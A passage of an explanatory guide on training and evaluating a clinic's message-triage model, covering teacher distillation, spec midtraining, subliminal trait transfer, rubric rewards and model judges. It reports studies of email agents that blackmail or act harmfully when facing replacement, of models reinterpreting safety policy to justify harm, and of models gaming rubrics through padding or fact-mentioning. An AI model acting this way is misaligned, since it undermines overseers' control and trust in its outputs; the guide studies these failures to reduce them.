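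The researchers then left out single steps. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. Without step 6, which revises the answers, it was 19%, barely better than no training. So nearly all of the benefit depended on the revision, even though the model that wrote the unrevised answers had already been told to follow the constitution. Such an instruction had been enough to reach 3% when the training scenarios resembled the tests, but it was not enough with advice, which resembles the tests much less.

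A team at Google DeepMind that adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash recommends that developers on a tight budget save their best model for the critique and rewrite. Even a bad first answer could lead to a better final one than a single attempt by the same model, provided the reviewer could rewrite it from scratch. This advice comes from an informal report rather than a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the Anthropic ablation.

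For the clinic, this suggests putting less effort into polishing messages and more into a second pass over the answers. A reviewing model given the nurses' guideline can remove reasons that the guideline doesn't support and add the ones a nurse would expect.

### Whose judgment the model learns

The judgment in the "difficult advice" set comes from the people who wrote Anthropic's constitution. Claude chose the dilemmas, answered them and revised its answers, and no panel of outside experts decided any of the cases. A teacher model's behavior can matter more than its ability. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 for the drafting because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the fault they were trying to remove.

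A company may fairly decide how its own product should behave, so the constitution is the right authority there, but a clinic's guideline is only a summary of what its nurses know. Suppose the guideline is to call patients who "may be reacting to a new medicine". The model has to decide whether dizziness on standing counts, and how bad it must be. The rewriting step will make the answer sound more like the guideline whichever way the model decides. If the nurses keep deciding differently from the model on the same kind of message, the guideline needs another sentence to cover that kind of message.

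### Principles first, demonstrations second

The fourth form of answer contains no cases. Examples of good behaviour often fit several different principles, a problem that Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address in *Model Spec Midtraining*. The clinic had the same problem with its older dizzy patients on new medicines, and dealt with it by varying the cases. Li, Wichers and colleagues instead teach the model the intended principle before it sees any demonstrations. They train it on synthetic documents that discuss a "model spec", a statement of how the model should behave and why. This step is called "midtraining" because it comes between general pre-training and training on demonstrations.

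For their clearest test, they wrote a set of chats in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of a Llama model on documents about different specs, then trained both on the same chats. The copy given the affordability spec came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats alone could not have produced this difference, because they were identical for both copies.

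The method also worked on a harder problem. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested two Qwen models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to do something harmful about it. The demonstrations were simple one-turn conversations. These are the shares of tests in which the models misbehaved:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
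| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Combining documents with demonstrations worked far better than using either alone. With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. But this advantage may shrink with scale. When Qwen3-32B trained on up to 80,000 demonstrations with reasoning, it did about as well without the documents, although by then both versions were too close to zero for the test to distinguish them.

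The content of the documents also matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added many detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful act 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. A clinic's guideline could therefore include the reason for a rule. "Call patients on a new medicine who feel dizzy" doesn't specify what to do about a patient who feels faint. Adding "because they may fall" makes that easier for a model to work out.

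Kutasov and colleagues had similar success combining documents about the constitution with stories about well-behaved AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They also turned each document into a chat by having Claude write a question for the document to answer. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than the chats did. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that chats full of new claims may teach an assistant to make things up.

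OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports weaker results. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that chose the right action, and another copy on documents about systems that chose the wrong one. The two copies scored differently on questions close to the documents. They mostly scored alike on realistic chat tests, and on tests with tools they were no different from a model trained on neither set. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on the bad examples did better.

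Two differences may explain the contrast. First, OpenAI's documents were stories about AI systems in general and didn't set out principles for the model itself. Second, the later training consisted of mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no demonstrations of the intended conduct, and Li, Wichers and colleagues had found that documents achieve much less without demonstrations. Later training seems to matter in other work too. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the advantage of documents that taught compassion for animals disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the effect survived reinforcement learning, but that training itself targeted harmlessness.

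Midtraining is also hard. The team at Google DeepMind spent weeks without seeing any benefit and often damaged the model's general abilities. Their early models could recite the intended traits before they reliably acted on them. Li, Wichers and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents, while the clinic's 12,000 short messages probably come to a few million tokens. Attaching reasons to the decisions is therefore more realistic for a clinic.

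### What a student inherits from its teacher

Whatever form the answers take, the student learns the teacher's faults along with its judgment, including its mistaken decisions. If three teachers each miss 10% of urgent messages and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8%. But if all three tend to classify understated messages as routine, the vote is no better on those messages than a single teacher. Using several teachers therefore removes individual errors but not shared ones, and a model that filters the answers will also miss the shared errors if it has the same tendency. Correcting shared errors requires a decision made independently of the models, either by a nurse or by a rule that a nurse has checked.

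A close match to the teacher can be a bad sign. The labels in the benchmark Chouhan and Perry used come from one small model, which gives the same label only 73.5% of the time when asked again. The benchmark's makers therefore warn that a score much above 75% reflects "the teacher's quirks rather than the task". Chouhan and Perry's best model scored 80%, and they interpret its lead as closer agreement with the teacher rather than better decisions.

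False confidence can also pass from teacher to student. If the teacher gives the dizzy man a 95% chance of needing a call, the student learns to be nearly certain about a case on which nurses split. Averaging helps when the teachers differ. Estimates of 95%, 90% and 40% average to 75%, which describes a doubtful case better than the first teacher's 95%. If all three teachers give 95%, the average is still 95%, however the nurses would vote. The clinic can check for overconfidence with the 300 synthetic examples that its nurses already review. It counts how often the nurses said "call" on messages that the teachers gave about a 90% chance. If the nurses said "call" on only 70% of those messages, the targets are too extreme, and the clinic can move them all towards 50%.

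#### Reasons that did not produce the decision

Suppose the clinic asks a model to explain the calls recorded in its 20,000 old messages, which have no reasons on file. For one dizzy patient, the model writes that a new medicine raised the risk of a fall. The nurse had called because she knew the patient lived alone, which the message didn't mention. The model's explanation is medically sound and fits the decision, but it teaches the student a rule the nurse didn't use.

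A filter can remove reasons that contradict the message or mention facts missing from it, but it can't detect whether a reason affected the decision. If several teachers give the same explanation, that shows only that the explanation is obvious. When a model made the decision, a better check is for the clinic to delete the mention of the new tablets from the message and ask the teacher again. If the decision and the confidence stay the same, the tablets didn't determine the decision.

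A reason can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the decision was actually made. In the "difficult advice" set, the reviewing model rewrote the reasons after an answer already existed, and the instruction that had shaped the first draft was removed before training. Those reasons still improved the student's behaviour. They had to justify the decision and also hold in the next case. For the old messages, the clinic would do better to have nurses mark the explanations they would accept than to ask what a colleague was thinking two years ago.

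#### Patterns that no single example shows

A student can also learn an unintended behaviour from a set of examples that are each fine on their own. The Google DeepMind team wanted to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, and wrote good examples of it doing so. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?". Nearly every example had shown a request for clarification, so the model learned to ask whether or not the question was unclear.

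Reviewers can't catch this by reading examples one at a time. The team now has a model read batches of examples and list recurring patterns, merges the lists, and counts each pattern across a larger sample. In one dataset, many answers began by validating the user's feelings. Removing those answers and retraining only reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of the model's replies. The clinic should look for similar patterns in its own data. If every explanation for a call mentions a new medicine, the model may start to recommend calls for any patient who mentions one.

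### Traits with no visible trace

A student model can inherit a trait from its teacher through training data in which a reader would find no sign of that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as "subliminal learning", and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards anything except numbers and separators. A student trained on the lists, without ever seeing the instruction, answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

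The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. The student sometimes copies these number frequencies by shifting towards the teacher's whole internal state, which also gives it the teacher's preference, although it could learn only the frequencies. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes this shift as a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens in each example accounted for about 70% of the difference between a biased teacher and a neutral one. But finding those tokens requires comparing biased and neutral versions of the teacher, so a developer has to know which trait to look for.

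The effect isn't limited to numbers. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had biased teacher models write solutions to school mathematics problems, then removed every solution that mentioned the animal or got the answer wrong. Across five student models, the probability of naming the animal still rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 13.3 points for one Gemma model. So filtering for content and correctness, as most synthetic data pipelines do, doesn't prevent the effect, and rewording the prompts often failed as well.

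Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it depended heavily on the prompt. One student named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 13% of the time without a system prompt, compared with a baseline of 9%.

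Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect with full fine-tuning too. They also tested the common belief that teacher and student must be copies of the same model. When the two were copies, 97% of the students beat every control student, and the typical gain among those was 35 points. With a teacher of a different architecture, 14% did, and the typical gain was 2.5 points. Choosing a teacher from another family therefore greatly weakens the effect but doesn't rule it out. The models were very small, with 160 million to about a billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues tried many training settings to see whether transfer could happen at all, so their figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary training.

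They also found that traits pass more reliably, and with less training, when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token than when it learns from text alone. A target that is a distribution over only "call" and "wait" probably leaves much less room for a hidden trait than a paragraph of reasons or probabilities for 50,000 tokens, because it is a single number per message.

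Using several teachers should dilute a trait that only one of them has, though none of these experiments tested that. Yanagisawa and colleagues found a more direct remedy in penalising the student for moving away from its original behaviour, with a penalty that is strongest at the start of training and then fades. It reduced the average rise from 3.3 points to 0.9 and kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics, although one model lost about 7 points of that gain and the Gemma model still acquired part of the trait. Applying the penalty late in training worked much worse.

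Most of these teachers had been told to love an animal, and nobody has shown that a habit such as underrating polite complaints passes from teacher to student through unrelated text. In the clinic's data, that habit would be in the decisions themselves and do far more damage. The clinic's first concern should therefore be choosing a teacher whose decisions its nurses have tested. Hidden traits are a secondary concern, but they make a teacher from a different model family than the student preferable.

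## Scoring the model's answers with rubrics and model judges

After fine-tuning, the clinic can improve its model with GRPO, which requires a score for every answer the model writes. With eight answers to each of the 12,000 messages, there are 96,000 answers, far more than the nurses could score, so a model judge has to score them. The nurses influence the scores mainly through the rubric.

### From rubric to reward

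Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward with a weighted sum:

reward = total weight of the criteria that the answer meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria

A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is divided to keep rewards between 0 and 1, so a message with ten criteria doesn't count for more than one with four.

Suppose the clinic's model writes three answers to the dizzy man. Answer A says a nurse will call him today and that he should keep taking the tablets until then. Answer B gives him careful written advice but no call. Answer C tells him to sit down when he feels dizzy and stop the tablets if the dizziness bothers him.

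| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges a call today | 5 | yes | no | no |
| Tells him not to stop the tablets before speaking to someone | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Explains how to avoid a fall | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Asks what other medicines he takes | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 8/12 = 0.67 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

The average reward is 0.47 and the standard deviation 0.22, so the advantages are about +0.9, +0.5 and −1.4. Training makes answers like A more likely and answers like C less likely. It also reinforces B, though less than A.

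If the clinic lowers the weight of the call from 5 to 3, the rewards become 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the advantages become +0.5, +0.9 and −1.4, and B scores highest. A and B both meet the criterion about the tablets, so their order depends only on whether the call weighs more than the other two criteria together. Whoever sets that weight decides how much good advice can make up for not calling him. Adding criteria can also put B ahead. With the call back at 5, three new one-point criteria that only B meets would give B 10 points out of 15 and A only 8.

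Gunjal and colleagues tested an alternative in which the judge receives the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, then weighs the criteria itself and gives one overall score from 1 to 10. This is also cheaper. If the clinic's rubrics have six criteria each, checking every criterion separately takes 576,000 judgments per pass through the data, compared with 96,000 for overall scores.

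Gunjal and colleagues compared these methods by training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. The overall score with a rubric worked best, beating an overall score without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms and the weighted sum by a slight margin. They found the weighted sum easier to inspect but sometimes brittle. Using the same general criteria for every question, such as "the response is concise", did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

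The weights mattered less in their experiments than in the clinic example. In a later comparison, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. This makes sense if the better answer usually meets more criteria of every kind. The weights matter when each answer is better in a different way, as with A and B, and the clinic's main decision involves such a tradeoff.

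A rubric of this sort also drops the nurses' disagreement. Two of the three would call the dizzy man, but splitting the points in that proportion wouldn't preserve it. If an answer that arranges a call earned two thirds of the five points and one that doesn't earned one third, a model would earn the most on average by always arranging a call, so training would push it towards doing so. Fine-tuning on a distribution doesn't have this effect. To preserve the split in reinforcement learning, the clinic would have to ask the model for a probability and reward it for coming close to two thirds.

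### Expert rubrics and model-written rubrics

A model can write a rubric in seconds, and the evidence on whether such rubrics are good enough looks contradictory at first.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already said which was better. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Seven models then tried to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one. These are the results for four of them:

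| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models were more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 percentage points and by about 26 on average. Extra computation didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but rose to 75% when it used only two criteria from each human rubric.

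The rubrics written by models often missed what the task depended on. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to include a request for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that used a made-up rate of 3% scored higher than one that asked for the rate. A nurse who reads "I feel dizzy, should I stop?" also needs to notice what information the patient has left out.

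Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models' criteria covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Of the models' criteria, 54% to 76% matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call the unmatched criteria "hallucinated", which is harsh, because a criterion the annotators didn't write down may still be sensible.

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, reached a much more favourable result by training on the rubrics. A small model writes eight answers to a health question. A frozen copy of the same model combines them into one answer, then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe it. GPT-4o checks the eight answers against those criteria, and each answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets. No human writes or labels anything. Jayalath and colleagues tried this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared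 it with training on the physician-written HealthBench rubrics. The self-written rubrics worked about as well on two of the three models, and on all three they worked better than a judge that only decided whether an answer matched the combined one.

Gunjal and colleagues had found something similar. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
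|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. *RubricBench* measures whether a judge picks the preferred answer in a single hard pair. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues favoured pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges without a rubric did worse than chance. The gap on ordinary pairs is probably smaller. The training studies measure the average result of thousands of comparisons between answers from one small model. Many of those answers differ in obvious ways that a rough rubric can detect, such as whether they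 include the advice to see a doctor. A rubric that ranks two answers correctly 60% of the time still moves the model towards better answers if its mistakes are random.

The models also wrote their rubrics from different material. *RubricBench* gave its models only the instruction, while Jayalath and colleagues gave theirs a worked answer to describe. In Gunjal and colleagues' table, the reference answer accounts for the difference between 32.0% and 35.9%. The model-written rubrics that matched the physicians' therefore contained expert knowledge from the answer instead of the criteria.

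A good average score shouldn't reassure the clinic much if the mistakes aren't random. On the safety questions in *RubricBench*, Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer only 25% to 29% of the time with model-written rubrics, and about 90% of the time with human-written ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested only about 80 such pairs, which they had selected to be misleading. Still, a reward that is wrong three times out of four would train the model in the wrong direction on those cases. A model-written rubric could work well on 290 of the clinic's 300 daily messages and reward the wrong answer on the ten understated ones, and the average score would hardly change.

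### Writing expert guidance once

In the finance studies of autumn 2026, experts still shape the rubrics but no longer write each one. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), financial experts wrote general guidance about evidence, calculation and how to allocate points. Models then drafted reusable criteria for 200 kinds of task, such as projecting a company's earnings, and the experts screened the criteria. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol researches the correct figures and writes the rubric. Claude Opus 5, a model from another company, then reopens every source and recalculates every figure. Neither model has access to the answers that the rubric will score.

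On three finance benchmarks with expert rubrics, the generated rubrics included 61%, 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria with the same expected values. Rubrics that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a single call included 33%, 33% and 46%. The reviews made the biggest difference. On the first benchmark, the share fell from 61% to 42% without the reviews, and to 56% without the reusable criteria.

In a blind comparison, three analysts each compared the expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions and chose the one they would rather grade with. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert rubric in 21, with 7 ties. The analysts work for LinqAlpha, the company behind the method, and Lee and colleagues note that the two kinds of rubric use different point formats. Analysts could therefore tell the two kinds apart, even without knowing which kind the experts had written. Some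 of the expert rubrics also contained confirmed errors. So the result shows that an expert's rubric for a single question isn't necessarily a gold standard, and that careful checking can do much to make up for the lack of an expert author.

Finance suits this method because many of the criteria have a correct value that a model can look up. Lee and colleagues haven't tested the rubrics as training rewards, and they acknowledge that their method costs more than simpler ones. It allows up to an hour of writing and 50 minutes of reviewing per question, which is reasonable for a test of 100 questions but not for 12,000 training messages.

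The clinic could still have a model draft a rubric for each of the 60 clinical situations in its grid of cases and have nurses correct the drafts. At five minutes per rubric, the corrections would take five hours in total, and each rubric could be used for every message written for its situation. The nurses should concentrate on what *RubricBench* found missing: facts the patient left out, and answers that sound helpful but shouldn't be given.

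*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) improves rubrics automatically by testing them on sample answers. The procedure starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for requirements the draft missed and removes any that the weak model meets more often than the strong one or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

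Tkachenko and colleagues used these rubrics to rank eight models' answers on four benchmarks and compared the ranking with the one from expert rubrics. The average correlation was 0.428, where 1 would mean the same order every time. This is only moderate agreement, although the realistic maximum is below 1 because two experts' rubrics wouldn't produce identical rankings either. The best alternative method, RRD, achieved 0.393.

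The small improvement carried over to training. Tkachenko and colleagues trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 HealthBench questions, one with RRD's rubrics and one with Rubricon's. On 500 other questions, graded against the physicians' rubrics, the Rubricon copy scored 0.0315 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.043). Because only the rubrics differed, this shows that better rubrics produce a better-scoring model, which the correlation alone couldn't establish. The Rubricon copy stayed ahead when two other judges re-scored the answers. For HealthBench, though, both methods had received an expert-written answer to each question, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result.

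### Collecting points without judging better

A model in training learns to do whatever earns points, and a rubric can reward things that accompany good judgment rather than the judgment itself. The most common problem is a criterion that an answer can meet by mentioning a fact without drawing the right conclusion from it.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics shows how much this can matter. A patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and the standard formula gives a full correction of 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate. The reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting too fast is harmful. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the rubric is worth 5.3 points. An answer could recommend all 780 milliequivalents and still earn 2.9 points, or 55%, by applying the formula, using the patient's data, saying that his condition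 calls for caution and mentioning the danger of correcting too fast. An answer that gave the safe dose and nothing else would earn at most 1.9 points, or 36%.

Lee and colleagues saw the same weakness when they compared rubric generators. Other methods covered 47% to 95% of the experts' criteria when only the topic had to match, and some covered more than FinAutoRubric did. But most of the criteria these methods wrote didn't give the correct value, and a criterion like "Discusses the company's debt" doesn't distinguish a right figure from a plausible wrong one. Qworld, one of the methods with the widest coverage, agreed least with the experts about which answers were better.

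For the dizzy man, "mentions the new tablets" is a criterion of this kind. "Says that the new tablets may be causing the dizziness, so he should speak to someone before the next dose" is harder to satisfy by accident. The clinic can also test a criterion with messages from two patients. If one started the tablets on Monday and the other has taken them for ten years, the same answer shouldn't earn full marks for both.

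Scoring by weighted sum can also make answers longer. An extra sentence can earn a point and usually can't lose one, so the safest policy for a model in training is to include everything. Such a model would tell the dizzy man to stand up slowly, drink water, check his blood pressure, list his medicines, and call an ambulance if he has chest pain. Each piece of advice is reasonable, but a dizzy 58-year-old may stop reading before he reaches the line about a nurse phoning him.

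Some evidence suggests that medical rubrics already favour completeness over the way physicians write. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the expert-written answers in HealthBench don't score highly under the benchmark's own expert rubrics, so they treated those answers as examples instead of ideal answers. Fine-tuning on experts' answers also gave the lowest score in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison. The experts may have written in a hurry, or they may have left out what the patient didn't need and lost points for every omission. In both cases, a model that scores far above the experts on such a rubric hasn't necessarily become a better clinician.

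Rubricon includes a partial remedy that imitates a student looking for loopholes. One model writes deliberately bad answers that the current rubric might not penalise. A second model, given only the task and the answer, lists the defects, which become new criteria. This step raised the correlation with expert rankings from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain of any step in the first round. Removing misleading criteria at the end raised the correlation from 0.395 to 0.408 and shortened the average rubric from 31 criteria to about 27. These figures measure how well the rubrics rank existing answers. Training a student against a rubric for thousands of steps is a much more intensive search for loopholes than having a model write a few bad answers.

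FinAutoRubric limits the problem by requiring that more than half of the points go to what the question asks for, with supporting steps sharing the rest. In one rubric, the two financial ratios the user had requested held exactly half of the points until the reviewing model raised each from 25 points to 30 and cut an intermediate figure from 25 to 15. Dropping all but the essential criteria can go too far, however, as it lowered the trained model's score from 37.2% to 34.9% in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues.

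The clinic could also make some criteria compulsory. For example, an answer that lets the dizzy man stop his tablets on his own could get zero reward, however good the rest is. A nurse should also spend ten minutes on each important rubric trying to write an answer that earns full marks but would harm the patient. Since length is easy to measure, the clinic should track it during training and have someone read the answers if they double in length as the reward rises.

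### When the judge misapplies a good rubric

A model judge can score badly even with a good rubric. Given human-written rubrics, the best judge in *RubricBench* still chose the wrong answer in about 15% of pairs. The answers in some of those pairs were probably too close in quality to rank, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also read the judges' explanations and found recurring errors in how the judges applied the criteria.

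In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B because it explained the problem better. In another, the user wanted a screenplay about a real professional quarterback. The judge wrote that neither answer met that requirement, then decided by counting the criteria each met. When two answers met every criterion, a judge invented a new one to choose between them.

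An overall score allows this kind of error, because the judge can detect that an answer to the dizzy man arranges no call and still give it 8 out of 10 for kindness. With a weighted sum, the judge only marks the criteria and a program adds up the points. Yet Gunjal and colleagues got better results with the overall score, perhaps because a judge that sees the whole answer can mark down one that meets the criteria but makes no sense. The clinic can combine the two methods by having a program enforce the compulsory criteria and asking the judge for an overall score on the rest. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also suggest separating compulsory criteria from optional ones, but they didn't test it.

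A judge can also be right for a bad reason. It may prefer answer A because A is short and polite, when A is better because it arranges a call. Measuring how often the judge's choices match the nurses' won't reveal this, and the judge will go wrong when a short, polite answer leaves out the call. The clinic can ask the judge to quote the sentence that meets each criterion and have a program confirm that the sentence is in the answer. Deleting the sentence and scoring the answer again is a stronger test, because an unchanged score shows that the judge was relying on something else.

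The student's reasons have the same problem. The criterion "Arranges a call today" gives full marks to an answer that arranges to call the dizzy man because of his age, and the student may then learn to call every 58-year-old. FinAutoRubric scores reasons separately. On questions with more than one defensible conclusion, it gives 6/13 of the points to the conclusion and the rest to the evidence and reasoning.

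Criteria about judgment are harder to apply consistently than numerical ones. When three judges scored six recent models on Lee and colleagues' questions, the standard deviation between the judges was 0.8 to 1.8 points on numerical criteria and 2.3 to 7.0 points on criteria about judgment. Every model also scored higher on judgment than on anything else. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 86.5% on judgment and 70.3% on the numerical criteria. The models may be better at judgment than at arithmetic, but a criterion that accepts any well-supported conclusion is also easier to satisfy, and the judge must decide what counts as well supported. A rubric therefore reduces the judge's discretion least on the criteria for which the clinic wanted an expert.

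A rubric can partly make up for a weaker judge. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with judges of several sizes, and the trained models scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge. Before training starts, the nurses should mark about 100 answers against the rubric and compare their marks with the judge's, criterion by criterion. Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, so two nurses should mark each answer. If they can't agree on a criterion, the clinic should rewrite it before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

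### Judges that favour related models

A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge also favours student models trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small Mistral model was trained on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers to two public sets of questions.

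The leakage score measures how far each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers, as a share of that average. If two equally good students each win 60% of the time when their own teacher judges and 40% when the other does, the score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students was 23.6%. If they were evenly matched, each would win about 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other, so the choice of judge would decide which student looked better.

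Teacher and judge don't have to be the same model, as the results for this pair show:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

The second row should concern developers who use open models, because many of these models were trained on outputs from another company's model, and their makers don't always disclose this.

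The effect isn't universal. The score was close to zero between the GPT-4o and Llama students, and every large score involved Gemini. The models are several generations old, but the pattern across questions probably still holds. The bias was weakest in mathematics and stronger on questions with more than one good answer, such as writing tasks, so a clinic should expect to be exposed to it.

The judges didn't seem to recognise their own students, doing no better than guessing when asked directly. But a small classifier identified which student had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

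GRPO cancels part of this bias. If the judge adds 0.1 to every answer because the student sounds like the judge, the group's average also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. But if some answers in a group sound more like the judge than others, training rewards the resemblance. The bias does the most harm when the clinic compares finished models, which is a reason to use a different judge for the final test.

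Li, Sun and colleagues also tried to correct the judge, using pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. They counted how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred an answer from a related student and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake.

| Correction | Difference between the two error rates |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
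| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

Asking for fairness had no effect. Paraphrasing failed here, although removing style had helped in the other experiment. Only the adjustment that used separate examples removed more than half of the bias.

The leakage score also depends on how the student learns. It was 23.6% when students imitated a teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when the teacher just chose between pairs of answers that the student had written. The easiest precaution for the clinic is therefore to take the training answers from one family of models and the judge from another. Autodata's legal experiment didn't do this during training, when Kimi-K2.6 both wrote and applied the rubrics. Using separate families won't correct a bias that all models share, so the nurses should also score some answers to understated messages themselves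 and compare their marks with the judge's.

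## Checking that the model learned the intended judgment

A rising reward shows only that the clinic's model is getting better at whatever the judge scores. The model may have learned to judge messages as the nurses do, or it may have learned which words usually go with a call. Training scores could look the same in both cases, so the clinic needs tests that tell them apart.

### A blind test on real messages

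The most important test uses the expert reference set of 300 real messages. A program compares the model's decisions on all of them with the decisions the nurses made before seeing any model's answers.

The model's written replies are harder to assess. A nurse could write her own replies to 50 of the messages, and someone else could pick the better reply in each pair without knowing which one the model wrote. That person should have had no part in the training data, the guideline or the rubric. Otherwise, a good result might mean only that the model follows the guideline, including its mistakes. All three of the clinic's nurses worked on these materials, so the clinic would have to borrow a nurse from elsewhere to compare the replies. If a model does some of the grading, it should come from a different model family than the teacher and the judge used in training.

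A result on a few hundred cases has a margin of error. For an agreement rate p on n cases, the 95% margin is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the model agrees with the nurses on 80% of 200 messages, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 5.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 74.5% to 85.5%. Using all 300 messages narrows the margin to 4.5 points, and halving that margin would take four times as many.

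The mix of messages also affects the accuracy score. A third of the reference set is urgent, compared with a tenth of the clinic's ordinary messages. A model that is right on 90% of urgent messages and 75% of routine ones scores 80% on the reference set but would score 76.5% on the clinic's ordinary messages. The clinic should report accuracy separately for urgent and routine messages.

Whether 80% is good depends on how often the nurses agree with each other. In the earlier example with ten messages, two nurses agreed 80% of the time on average, and the model agreed with an individual nurse just as often. The model and the average nurse each matched the majority answer 90% of the time. So the model did as well as a nurse by either measure, but comparing its 90% with the nurses' 80% would make it wrongly appear better. The model's one error against the majority was on the message about the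 baby who was "not himself today", and that error matters more than any of these percentages.

The clinic also wants to know whether training helped. Suppose it tests the untrained and trained models on the same 200 cases. On 20 of them only the trained model is right, and on 10 only the untrained one is. Training raised accuracy by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 5.3, so the clinic can't quite rule out luck. If it had tested the two models on different sets of 200 cases, the margin would be nearly 8 points.

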